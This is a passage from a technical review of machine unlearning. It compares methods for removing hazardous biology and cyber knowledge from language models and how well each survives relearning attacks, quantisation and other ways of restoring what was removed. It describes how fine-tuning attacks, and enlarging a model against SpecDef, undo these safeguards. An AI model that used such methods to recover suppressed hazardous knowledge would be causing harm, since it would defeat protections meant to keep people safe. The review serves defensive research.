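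None of the three tests involves fine-tuning, so the triangle is not evidence about relearning attacks. The researchers also tuned each method separately for each model and report a single setting, so the results are again individual points rather than a frontier. Quantisation suggests one way that an edit which does little damage could also be easy to reverse. If unlearning changes the weights by less than the rounding step, rounding can turn the original and the unlearned weights into the same numbers. On Llama, quantisation brought back 86 per cent of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed.

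### Tracing a frontier for one method

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) repeats Che and colleagues' negative result with a newer method, K-FADE. K-FADE resisted retraining on Wikipedia text better than the older methods did, but it did not resist retraining on documents related to the removed subject, and the paper reports that no method it tested was robust. A developer who still controls the weights can reapply the same edit with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but this does not help once the weights are public.

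Chen and colleagues come closer to tracing a real frontier because they vary how many weights FRP removes. The figures below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors. The usefulness score combines nine measures on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack consisted of retraining the model on retained material only.

| Share of weights removed from the targeted layers (%) | Usefulness before attack | Extraction strength after attack |
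|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| Oracle model | 0.593 | 0.059 |

Within this one method, every gain in robustness came with some loss of usefulness. The last row shows that a model can be both robust and useful, at least if it never learned the material. FRP was also more robust than RMU. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of the small model with about the same usefulness, a stronger attack that included the forget set raised extraction strength 1.9 to 4.9 times as much with RMU as with FRP.

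On a 3-billion-parameter model, whether NPO or FRP does better depends on the attack. Averaged over three sizes of forget set, usefulness was 0.663 after NPO, about the same as in the oracle, and 0.555 after a typical FRP setting. After retraining on retained material only, extraction strength was 0.108 for NPO and 0.127 for FRP, so NPO was better on both measures. The stronger attack raised extraction strength to 0.281 for NPO and 0.195 for FRP. Under that attack, NPO is better on usefulness and FRP is better on extraction strength, so both could lie on the frontier.

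*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method, JensUn, that appears to avoid the tradeoff. After 400 steps of unlearning, the model's replies had a win rate of 0.53, where 0.5 is the ideal. After retraining on either unrelated text or the retain set, it answered only 3 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on the forget sets for two of the five topics it had unlearned. Accuracy on the other three topics was 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000.

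Lengthening unlearning from 200 to 400 steps made JensUn robust without lowering its win rate from 0.48, so an existing method can gain robustness without losing general quality. But a win rate measures the overall quality of replies and could miss a loss of knowledge close to the forgotten facts. Retraining on two topics may also be a weaker test of recovery on the other three than retraining on some facts about a topic and testing on other facts about the same topic.

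### Damage that standard tests miss

Some methods may seem selective only because general tests overlook damage to neighbouring knowledge. Li and colleagues had already found that scores on the virology part of MMLU fell steeply while the average barely changed. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses systematically. They took keywords from the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and discarded any question answerable from the forget set.

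For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, this left 105 questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after. After unlearning, 45.7 per cent of the answers got the lowest mark, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, but its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent and its MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 7.0.

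Ko and colleagues also trained a model to write harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the worst cases. On the 75 questions they kept for RMU, the original model averaged 7.7, while 98.7 per cent of the unlearned model's answers got the lowest mark. Because they selected the questions for failure, the results show that a search can find such gaps, but not how often a user would run into one.

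The gaps were hard to repair. The team took a model that had unlearned a set of harmful replies and trained it on the harmless questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised the average score on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, though these were questions the model was trained on. The share of harmful replies to the forget set rose from zero to 10 per cent, and a new search found more gaps, with 65.5 per cent of answers getting the lowest score. Training the model to match the original's predictions left fewer new gaps (15.0 per cent), but the share of harmful replies rose to 90 per cent. This looks like a tradeoff between selectivity and robustness, although the evidence comes from one unlearning method and two simple repairs.

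This kind of search takes a lot of computation and has to start again for every model. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) propose a measure that takes less computation, for image classifiers that have to forget an entire class of images. They first looked at the 2, 5 and 10 per cent of retained images whose representations were closest to the forgotten class. Many methods preserved overall accuracy on retained images but lost more accuracy on these closest ones.

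Their measure, written OU@$\varepsilon$, needs no retained pictures. It takes pictures from the forget set and alters each by at most $\varepsilon$, usually so as to push it towards the boundary with other classes. For each altered picture $x$, it removes the forgotten classes from the original model's predictions and scales up the rest to add up to 1, giving $\tilde p_{\text{original}}$. It then measures how far the unlearned model's predictions differ from these:

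$$\text{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; D\big(\tilde p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{unlearned}}(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. Suppose the forgotten class is "cat", and the original model gives an altered picture 50 per cent for cat, 40 for dog and 10 for deer. Without cats, this becomes 80 per cent dog and 20 per cent deer. An unlearned model that gives exactly those figures adds nothing to the score. One that gives 20 per cent dog and 80 per cent deer has lost some of its ability to tell dogs from deer near the boundary, and adds 0.83.

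Ha and colleagues found that removal could cause damage near the boundary and still be easy to reverse. Pictures of the forgotten class often remained clustered in the network's representations, so a few examples, or even one, were enough to restore recognition. They report that their own method, Spotter, reduces both problems by limiting changes near the boundary and scattering the forgotten cluster.

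The measure would be hard to apply to a language model. A classifier has a short list of classes, so it is clear what the model should predict once one is deleted. But nobody can list every sentence that expresses a piece of hazardous virology and delete it from a language model's predictions, and experts may disagree about which answers near the boundary the model should keep. For now, the practical options are fixed sets of neighbouring questions, which can miss gaps, and searches like Ko and colleagues', which find gaps but don't show how common they are.

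### What a measured frontier can establish

Choosing better examples for an existing unlearning method can improve the tradeoff between forgetting and retention, as can using a better method. Starting from an unwanted output, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, searched the training data for examples whose gradients pointed the same way as that output's gradient, to use as the forget set, and for examples whose gradients pointed the opposite way, to use as the retain set. With these sets, existing algorithms achieved better combinations of forgetting and retention, even compared with sets drawn at random from correctly labelled data, so part of the algorithms' apparent limit came from the choice of examples.

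Stronger tests can make a method's tradeoff look worse. On Chen and colleagues' larger model, RMU's extraction strength was 0.123 after one attack and 0.755 after another. In Ko and colleagues' tests, a model that had lost one point on MMLU lost nearly half the marks on questions about neighbouring topics. The published comparisons therefore support the modest version of the tradeoff claim for most of the methods they cover, though JensUn is an exception on the measures its researchers used. They cannot establish that every possible edit to a trained model involves the same tradeoff.

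## What does durable removal cost when the whole network is disturbed?

Some methods favor robustness and leave the model in need of repair. The most thorough damage or replace every weight in the network, without first locating the unwanted knowledge, and then rebuild the abilities worth keeping. Rebuilding takes computing power, and any ability it misses is lost.

### Starting again from random weights

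Lee and colleagues trained models to imitate an oracle, and only those that started from random weights resisted relearning. Developers rarely have an oracle, so the team repeated the procedure with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed Korean in one small model, and multiplication and division in another. They then trained a student to match each teacher's next-token probabilities. Each student had the same design as its teacher but started from random weights.

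The teacher's weights still contain the suppressed knowledge, but the student receives only text and the teacher's next-token probabilities. One of the suppression methods, maximum entropy (MaxEnt), trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary when it reads forget-set text. This raised the teacher's prediction loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from treating every token as equally likely, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The teacher's probabilities therefore gave the student almost no information about Korean.

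Lee and colleagues tried GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU as the suppression method. With each, the student relearned the removed subject much more slowly than its teacher did, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. That teacher answered 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solved 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher.

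The student's dependence on the teacher also affects selectivity. If the original suppression also removed ordinary virology from the teacher's outputs, distillation into a fresh network would not pass that knowledge on either, and its loss would be as hard to reverse as the intended one. After a shallow removal, a little retraining can bring back neighbouring knowledge along with the target, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

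### UNDO

Lee and colleagues gave each student as many training steps as the original model had taken, which would be very expensive for a large model. Their cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), keeps part of the old network. It begins by suppressing the unwanted knowledge with a standard method such as MaxEnt. It then damages every weight in a copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

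Here $N$ is a set of random numbers like those used to initialize a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Finally, UNDO trains the damaged copy to match the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model. In the small-model experiments, this training stopped when the copy regained 95 per cent of the suppressed model's performance on retained material, or after one pass through the original training data.

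With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the copy is a new random network. Lee and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.5 paired with a random number of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight rather than adding noise, which fits their finding that $\beta$ usually made little difference, while a higher $\alpha$ consistently slowed relearning and lengthened the repair.

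On the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For the arithmetic models, the gain was meaningful only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, UNDO gave better combinations of retained ability and resistance to relearning than any other unlearning method in the comparison.

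The saving of 20 to 40 per cent is relative to a second training run. Counting the first run as well, the developer uses 1.6 to 1.8 times as much compute as one who filtered the data at the outset, ignoring labelling. The extra compute is much smaller if the developer was going to distil the model anyway. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding an unlearning step beforehand.

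### Compute as a third quantity

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, from which Lee and colleagues removed the biology and cyber knowledge covered by WMDP. UNDO still slowed relearning more than MaxEnt or RMU alone. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods reached similar combinations of MMLU and post-attack scores.

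Lee and colleagues blame too little retraining. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, and they repaired it with 300 million, or 0.015 per cent as many. They therefore had to limit the damage to $\alpha = 0.25$, because the model did not recover from more:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Setting $\alpha = 0.6$ had worked well on the small models, but it reduced Gemma to chance-level performance. The small models had needed about 35 per cent of their original training data to recover on the language task and about 20 per cent on the arithmetic task. For Gemma, 20 per cent would be 400 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times what Lee and colleagues used. They also lacked Google's training data, and their substitute may have covered fewer of the model's abilities.

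The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require repairing a heavily damaged model of this size using far more data. The tasks also differed in that hazardous biology is much harder to tell apart from the biology worth keeping than Korean is from English. Extra training on the teacher's outputs would not restore any ordinary biology that the teacher had already lost.

These experiments show that developers can trade compute as well as robustness and selectivity. With a fixed amount of repair, more damage increases robustness but reduces general ability, which looks like an ordinary tradeoff. With enough repair, the small models regained most of their ability even at high $\alpha$, but this took more compute. A frontier that leaves out compute may therefore reflect the researchers' budget as much as the limits of the method.

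The stronger version of the tradeoff claim, that no edit to a trained network can be both durable and selective, is false wherever the oracle itself meets both aims. A developer with unlimited compute could turn the network into the oracle by overwriting every weight and training again on filtered data. The useful question is how close a developer can get to that result with much less compute.

### Training against simulated attacks

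A developer can also leave most of the network's abilities in place and train it to resist retraining. The best-known method of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented as the first to give strong protection against a wide range of fine-tuning attacks. It starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, then repeats a cycle several hundred times. In each cycle, TAR runs short simulated relearning attacks on copies of the model, measures how well they worked, and adjusts the model so that the same attacks would work less well. The objective is

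$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when an attack has failed, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and retained ability. Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the end of a 64-step attack would take too much computation. TAR instead calculates how to change the weights of the attacked copy and applies the same change to the original.

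How well the model resisted attacks depended on how its training defined a failed attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on forget-set text, the model learned to make its error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fall. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. General ability here means accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one removed.

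| Knowledge removed | General ability, original (%) | General ability, RMU (%) | General ability, TAR (%) | Average post-attack score, RMU (%) | Average post-attack score, TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 | 64.9 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 27.1 |
| Cyber | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 | 42.2 | 28.6 |

TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points, a tradeoff that Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. The measure leaves out subjects related to the target, so this drop was in fairly distant knowledge. The loss in ordinary virology was probably larger, since damage usually increases with closeness to the target.

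Later tests of TAR found more damage to models' abilities and less protection than earlier tests had. In Che and colleagues' comparison, TAR resisted most fine-tuning attacks but left the model barely able to write. Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers that had already unlearned some pictures, and it added no resistance. Lee and colleagues could not find settings that preserved a reasonable level of ability.

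*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. At the lowest learning rate, TAR's model was still at 31 per cent after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it reached 60 per cent in 126 steps, compared with 40 for RMU and 30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any unlearning. The model without unlearning started at 48 per cent, so some of the rise in every model was probably new learning or practice with the questions. Even so, TAR's advantage depended heavily on the attacker's settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that their TAR models were weaker against some learning rates outside the simulated range, and against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

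Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the simulated attack with a single worst-case nudge to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is low when the model has forgotten, $\delta$ is a change to the weights, and $\rho$ is the largest size allowed for that change. If the model still fails to produce the knowledge after any small change to its weights, the first few steps of retraining should have little effect. But an attacker can change the weights by more than $\rho$, and Lee and colleagues found that the protection deteriorated under longer attacks. Rosati and colleagues compared NPO with and without the sharpness term. At the learning rate where TAR needed 126 steps, NPO needed 73 with the term and 66 without it, a difference smaller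 than the variation between runs. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues found about the same balance between MMLU and post-attack scores for sharpness-aware unlearning as for UNDO, so it did not clearly avoid the loss of general ability.

### Moving the weights further

Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers resisted relearning better the further unlearning had moved their weights. Weight divergence regularisation therefore rewards straight-line distance from the original weights $\theta_0$:

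$$L = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$$

They also tried weight distortion, which adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. It resembles UNDO, but the repair uses the correct labels for retained pictures instead of a suppressed model's outputs. Their remaining method was meant to create a barrier between the old and new networks, so that a network with weights halfway between them would perform badly. It created the largest barrier, but it moved the weights less and resisted relearning less well than the other two.

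Weight divergence regularisation and weight distortion were much more robust than earlier methods, but the most robust methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension", though their evidence is experimental and they hope later work will improve on it. The loss of performance may be greater in language models, where Wybitul and colleagues found weight divergence regularisation far more damaging than RMU.

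Moving a network's weights a long way does not by itself remove knowledge. In many networks, a developer could double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output. Removal should depend on the distance to the nearest set of weights that would express the knowledge, which need not be the original set. Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can increase this distance much, because a pretrained model is usually already close to good solutions for new tasks.

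Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, mix a little random noise into the weights at every step of unlearning, with image models, instead of damaging them once. They also propose a measure of robustness that adds up the remaining error over the steps of a relearning attack:

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big(\text{error}_t-\text{error}_{\text{best}}\big)$$

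Suppose the error falls by the same amount at every step and reaches its best value at step 4. A model that starts 0.8 above that value has a delay of $0.8+0.6+0.4+0.2=2$, and one that starts 0.4 above it has a delay of 1, although both recover fully at the same step. The measure therefore combines how badly the model performs before the attack with how slowly it recovers. It also cannot be used to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or is merely difficult to train.

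### Layered unlearning

An unlearning method can gain robustness without disturbing the whole network. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected, based on Deeb and Roger's results, that ordinary unlearning suppresses all the forgotten facts through one shared mechanism, and that retraining on any of those facts switches it off.

Their remedy is to unlearn in stages. They randomly divide the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. During the first stage the model must treat A differently from B and C, so whatever suppresses A must be specific to it. Later retraining on C should undo the suppression from the last stage but leave A suppressed.

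Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP questions. They retrained the model on one part of the set, either as multiple-choice questions or as ordinary text on the subject, and tested it on another part.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, after questions (%) | Layered RMU, after questions (%) | RMU, after text (%) | Layered RMU, after text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
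| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

With layered RMU, retraining on C brought back little of A, but retraining on A brought back slightly more of C than with ordinary RMU. An attacker is unlikely to have only the least useful part, so the worst case matters most. Across all the combinations Qian and colleagues tried, the highest post-attack score was 56 per cent with layered RMU and 54 per cent with ordinary RMU, so layering did not improve the worst case.

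Layering worked better with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. It lowered the highest post-attack score from 57 to 47 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57 to 55, compared with 58 for the original model. This is a real gain in robustness for a small loss of general ability, though MMLU is a poor measure of neighbouring knowledge and every attack left out the part used for testing. Layering also needs extra computation and careful tuning at each stage. The number of pairs of parts that the model must tell apart grows quickly, from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten.

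### A limit on defences that only slow retraining

Rosati and colleagues studied defences that make a model slow to retrain without necessarily removing any knowledge. A more sharply curved loss forces an attacker to take smaller training steps, because steps that are too large overshoot and make the model worse.

A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Replacing them with 1,000 and 0.001 gives the same output. But for an input of 1, adding 0.01 to the second weight now changes the output by 10 instead of 0.01, so a training step of ordinary size would severely disrupt the network.

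*Spectral Deformation*, or SpecDef, does something similar to selected layers of a large model. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology with ELM, one of the methods in Che and colleagues' comparison. Without SpecDef, the model reached 60 per cent on the WMDP questions within 20 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. Even a multiplier of a billion changed the MMLU score by 0.1 points.

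SpecDef removes nothing, so any knowledge that ELM left in the weights is still there. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning as effectively as harmful fine-tuning, which would deprive users of one of the main benefits of an open-weight model. By the usual measures, the result looks robust with almost no loss of other knowledge, but MMLU does not measure whether users can still fine-tune the model.

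Rosati and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions about the network, that an attacker who understands a defence like SpecDef can restore fast training by making the model larger, however the defence is adjusted. The required increase in size grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In tests on a model with 360 million parameters, strengthening the defence a hundredfold raised the increase from about 4 times to about 10 times. That might deter someone with little skill or money, but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues apply the conclusion to any defence that works only by slowing retraining.

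This limit on robustness holds however much neighbouring knowledge a developer gives up, because the proof does not depend on what the model retains or how far that overlaps with the target. It is therefore not a tradeoff with selectivity, and it provides no evidence that robust removal must harm neighbouring knowledge. It does give developers a reason to remove the knowledge itself, because enlarging a model can make it easier to train but cannot bring back facts that the weights no longer contain. An attacker would still have to find those facts and teach them to the model.

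## Why might a narrower edit also be harder to undo?

Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025 that many methods may be both damaging and easy to reverse because they suppress a hazardous fact mainly by damaging structure that the network also uses for harmless text. This would make the methods less selective. It would also make the removal fragile, because training on any text that uses the same structure would repair the damage. If they are right, an edit that leaves shared structure alone should do less harm and last longer.

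### What survived in fifty runs

Their main evidence comes from 50 runs in which they removed hazardous cyber knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and then ran the same relearning attack on every model. They divided each run at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent, which is very little damage. If the loss starts at 2.5, it rises to 2.5025, and the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a quarter of one per cent.

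The attacks restored accuracy at most to its level at the threshold. For example, if a run cut accuracy from 55 to 40 per cent before the threshold and to 28 per cent after it, retraining might restore it to 40 per cent but not to 55. Sondej and Yang think this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage, recovered almost everything.

The evidence for this finding is narrow. Sondej and Yang chose 0.1 per cent by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so the same runs cannot serve as an independent test of it. All 50 runs used one model, one subject and variants of one method. Older methods would have been little use in this experiment because they remove so little knowledge before reaching the threshold. When the researchers stopped GradDiff and Circuit Breakers (which pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original direction) at 0.1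 per cent, neither had lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

The threshold also separates early forgetting from late forgetting, and early forgetting might last for some other reason. For example, the first updates might remove the facts that are easiest to remove permanently. Using the later method RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs removed more knowledge before an attack, but the removal held up less well after it. This result is consistent with either explanation.

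Sondej and Yang checked one alternative explanation. When they let their method cause up to 1 per cent disruption, the post-attack score hardly improved, perhaps because accuracy had already reached the level of guessing. But the probability of generating the hazardous answers was still falling, so the model was still losing the knowledge, though not durably.

### How related text repairs a broad edit

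A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a hazardous text produces the input activation (10, 1) and a harmless text on the same subject produces (10, 0). A developer who wants to lower the output on the hazardous text by 10 could lower the first weight by 1 or the second weight by 10.

Lowering the first weight also lowers the output on the harmless text by 10. Retraining on harmless text corrects this error by raising the weight again, which also restores the hazardous output. Lowering the second weight leaves the harmless output unchanged, so the same retraining has no error to correct. Even if there were an error, retraining could not change the second weight, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and this weight's input is zero on the harmless text.

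Ordinary unlearning tends to lead to the first option, because a gradient step on the hazardous text moves the first weight ten times as far as the second.

Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict robustness without running an attack. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget-set and retain-set text. They score how much each weight matters to one set relative to the other, then compare the scores with $D$, the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights:

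$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},\qquad \text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

A high score means that the edit fell mainly on weights that matter more to the forget set. Across 30 unlearned models, the amount that an attack recovered had a rank correlation of −0.78 with this score and −0.36 with the distance the weights had moved. Without the models made with the paper's own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Where an edit falls therefore seems to matter more than how far it moves the weights. However, the score mostly separates methods that prune selected weights from methods that change every weight a little, and it ranks the latter poorly. The reasoning also weakens if the attacker has text from the forget set, which would activate the second input in the example.

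The structure that retraining repairs can be unrelated to the forgotten subject. Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers. They measured the similarity of two texts by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. By this measure, their filler text was about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as text about Harry Potter was. That may explain why the filler restored as much as the Harry Potter text did, though counting character edits is a crude measure of what two texts share inside a network.

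### CIR cleans each update

Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), treats directions common to many texts as irrelevant to any particular fact. It edits only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time and appear to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

On its first pass through the forget set, CIR changes nothing. It records the activation $a$ entering each MLP and the output gradient $g$ for every token, then calculates the mean and the principal components of each. On later passes, it removes from every activation the part that lies along the mean direction $m$, and then the parts along the top $k$ components $v_i$:

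$$a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{clean}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

It cleans the gradients in the same way, using their own mean and components, and builds the update from what remains:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_t g_{\text{clean},t}\,a_{\text{clean},t}^{\top}$$

CIR recalculates the components after every pass because they drift as the model changes. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

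In the two-input example, cleaning turns the hazardous activation (10, 1) into (0, 1), and the resulting update has no effect on the harmless text. The update is also much weaker on the hazardous text, because the hazardous activation's dot product with the cleaned version is 1, compared with 101 for its dot product with itself. The developer therefore has to take larger steps.

CIR can filter the updates from any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang preferred one that they call MLP breaking. Let $o$ be an MLP's current output on forget-set text and $o_0$ its original output. The loss is

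$$L=\frac{\max(0,\;o\cdot o_0)}{\text{average of }\lVert o_0\rVert^2}$$

The loss reaches zero when the new output is perpendicular to the old one. Circuit Breakers instead uses cosine similarity, which training can reduce by adding a large random vector to the output without removing anything. Sondej and Yang also tried lowering only the score of the correct token. The model stopped producing hazardous answers but could still identify them in a multiple-choice test.

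### MCU changes what the loss measures

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), by Xiao and colleagues, removes the dominant directions at an earlier stage, inside the loss. Before unlearning begins, it finds the mean direction $v_0$ and the top $K-1$ principal components of the original model's representations of the forget set. It then subtracts them from any representation $h$:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

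With the MLP-breaking loss, and with $h_0$ for the original representation, the result is

$$L_{\text{MCU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{P(h)\cdot P(h_0)}{\lVert P(h_0)\rVert^2}\right)$$

Suppose the original representation is (10, 1), with the dominant direction first. Changing the 10 to 0 lowers the ordinary MLP-breaking loss from 1 to 0.01, so training can remove almost all of the loss by damaging only the dominant direction. With MCU, the same change leaves the loss at 1, and only a change to the second number reduces it.

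The restriction applies only to the loss. Training also changes weights in earlier layers, which can move $h$ in any direction. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight update need not stay within the minor directions. MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the resulting update, so the two can be used together, and the combination resisted relearning better than MCU alone.

### RepSelect damps the strongest directions

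RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues, starts from the total weight gradient over the forget set, $G$. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern pairs an input direction $v_i$ with an output direction $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength.

The procedure begins by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on the forget set. This brings out knowledge or behaviour that the model might not otherwise show. With the adapter in place, RepSelect adds up the gradient over one pass through the forget set without changing the original weights. It then damps the $k$ strongest patterns, discards the adapter and changes the weights in a single step. The default $k$ is 512. For an input activation, the damping is

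$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The weakest of the $k$ directions keeps its full size, and a direction ten times as strong keeps a tenth of its size. RepSelect damps the output side in the same way, so each of the $k$ singular values changes from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_k^2/\sigma_i$. Values of 10, 5 and 1 become 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which reverses their order.

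Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version, which finds the directions from the retain set's gradient and divides by the squares of the singular values. They derive it by asking which edit forgets the most for a given disturbance to retained text. In a simplified case with separate directions, the best step along direction $i$ is proportional to $f_i/s_i$, where $f_i$ is the forget gradient and $s_i$ is the variance of retained text. Suppose a shared direction has a forget gradient of 10 and a variance of 100, while a rarer one has a value of 1 for both. The best steps are then in the ratio 0.1 to 1, and the two directions contribute equally to forgetting. The most selective edit therefore still uses the shared direction to some extent. The derivation doesn't model an attacker, so any gain in robustness needs a separate explanation.

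### How quickly an attack reverses a change

Xiao and colleagues offer one such explanation. For each principal component, they define the recovery ratio as the fraction of the change made by unlearning that a relearning attack reverses. They treat the attack as gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, where every step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and the fraction is larger in directions with more variance. After $T$ steps, with $\sigma_k^2$ the variance along component $k$ and $c$ a constant,

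$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

An attack of 10 steps reverses 99 per cent of the change if $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5, but only 5 per cent in a minor direction where $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.005. After 1,000 steps, the same formula gives 99 per cent for the minor direction too, so on its own it predicts slow recovery rather than permanent removal.

A similar calculation suggests why CIR cleans both activations and gradients. How fast an attack reverses a weight change depends on the product of two variances, one for the input direction and one for the output gradient. If each is a tenth as large, the attack takes about a hundred times as long.

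To argue that minor changes can last indefinitely, Xiao and colleagues consider what an attacker can learn from related texts. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation along a direction that texts from the same context have in common. In a batch of $B$ texts, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the attacker's gradient is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With 32 texts, the ratio is about 17 if $\rho$ is 0.9 and about 0.6 if $\rho$ is 0.01. They conclude that no amount of training on related text can reliably restore the minor directions, but that follows only if $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the ratio rises to 5.7 with 3,200 texts. The argument also assumes that $\rho$ is close to zero in minor directions.

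The theorem about recovery speed also uses a linear approximation of the network, which is reasonable only for small changes. It assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set, and that training on one text shifts the representations of all other texts in roughly the same way. Taken literally, this last assumption would make selective editing impossible, because an edit aimed at hazardous text would shift the representations of harmless text just as far. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a minor-direction edit would be selective, though it may describe how quickly an attack reverses a change.

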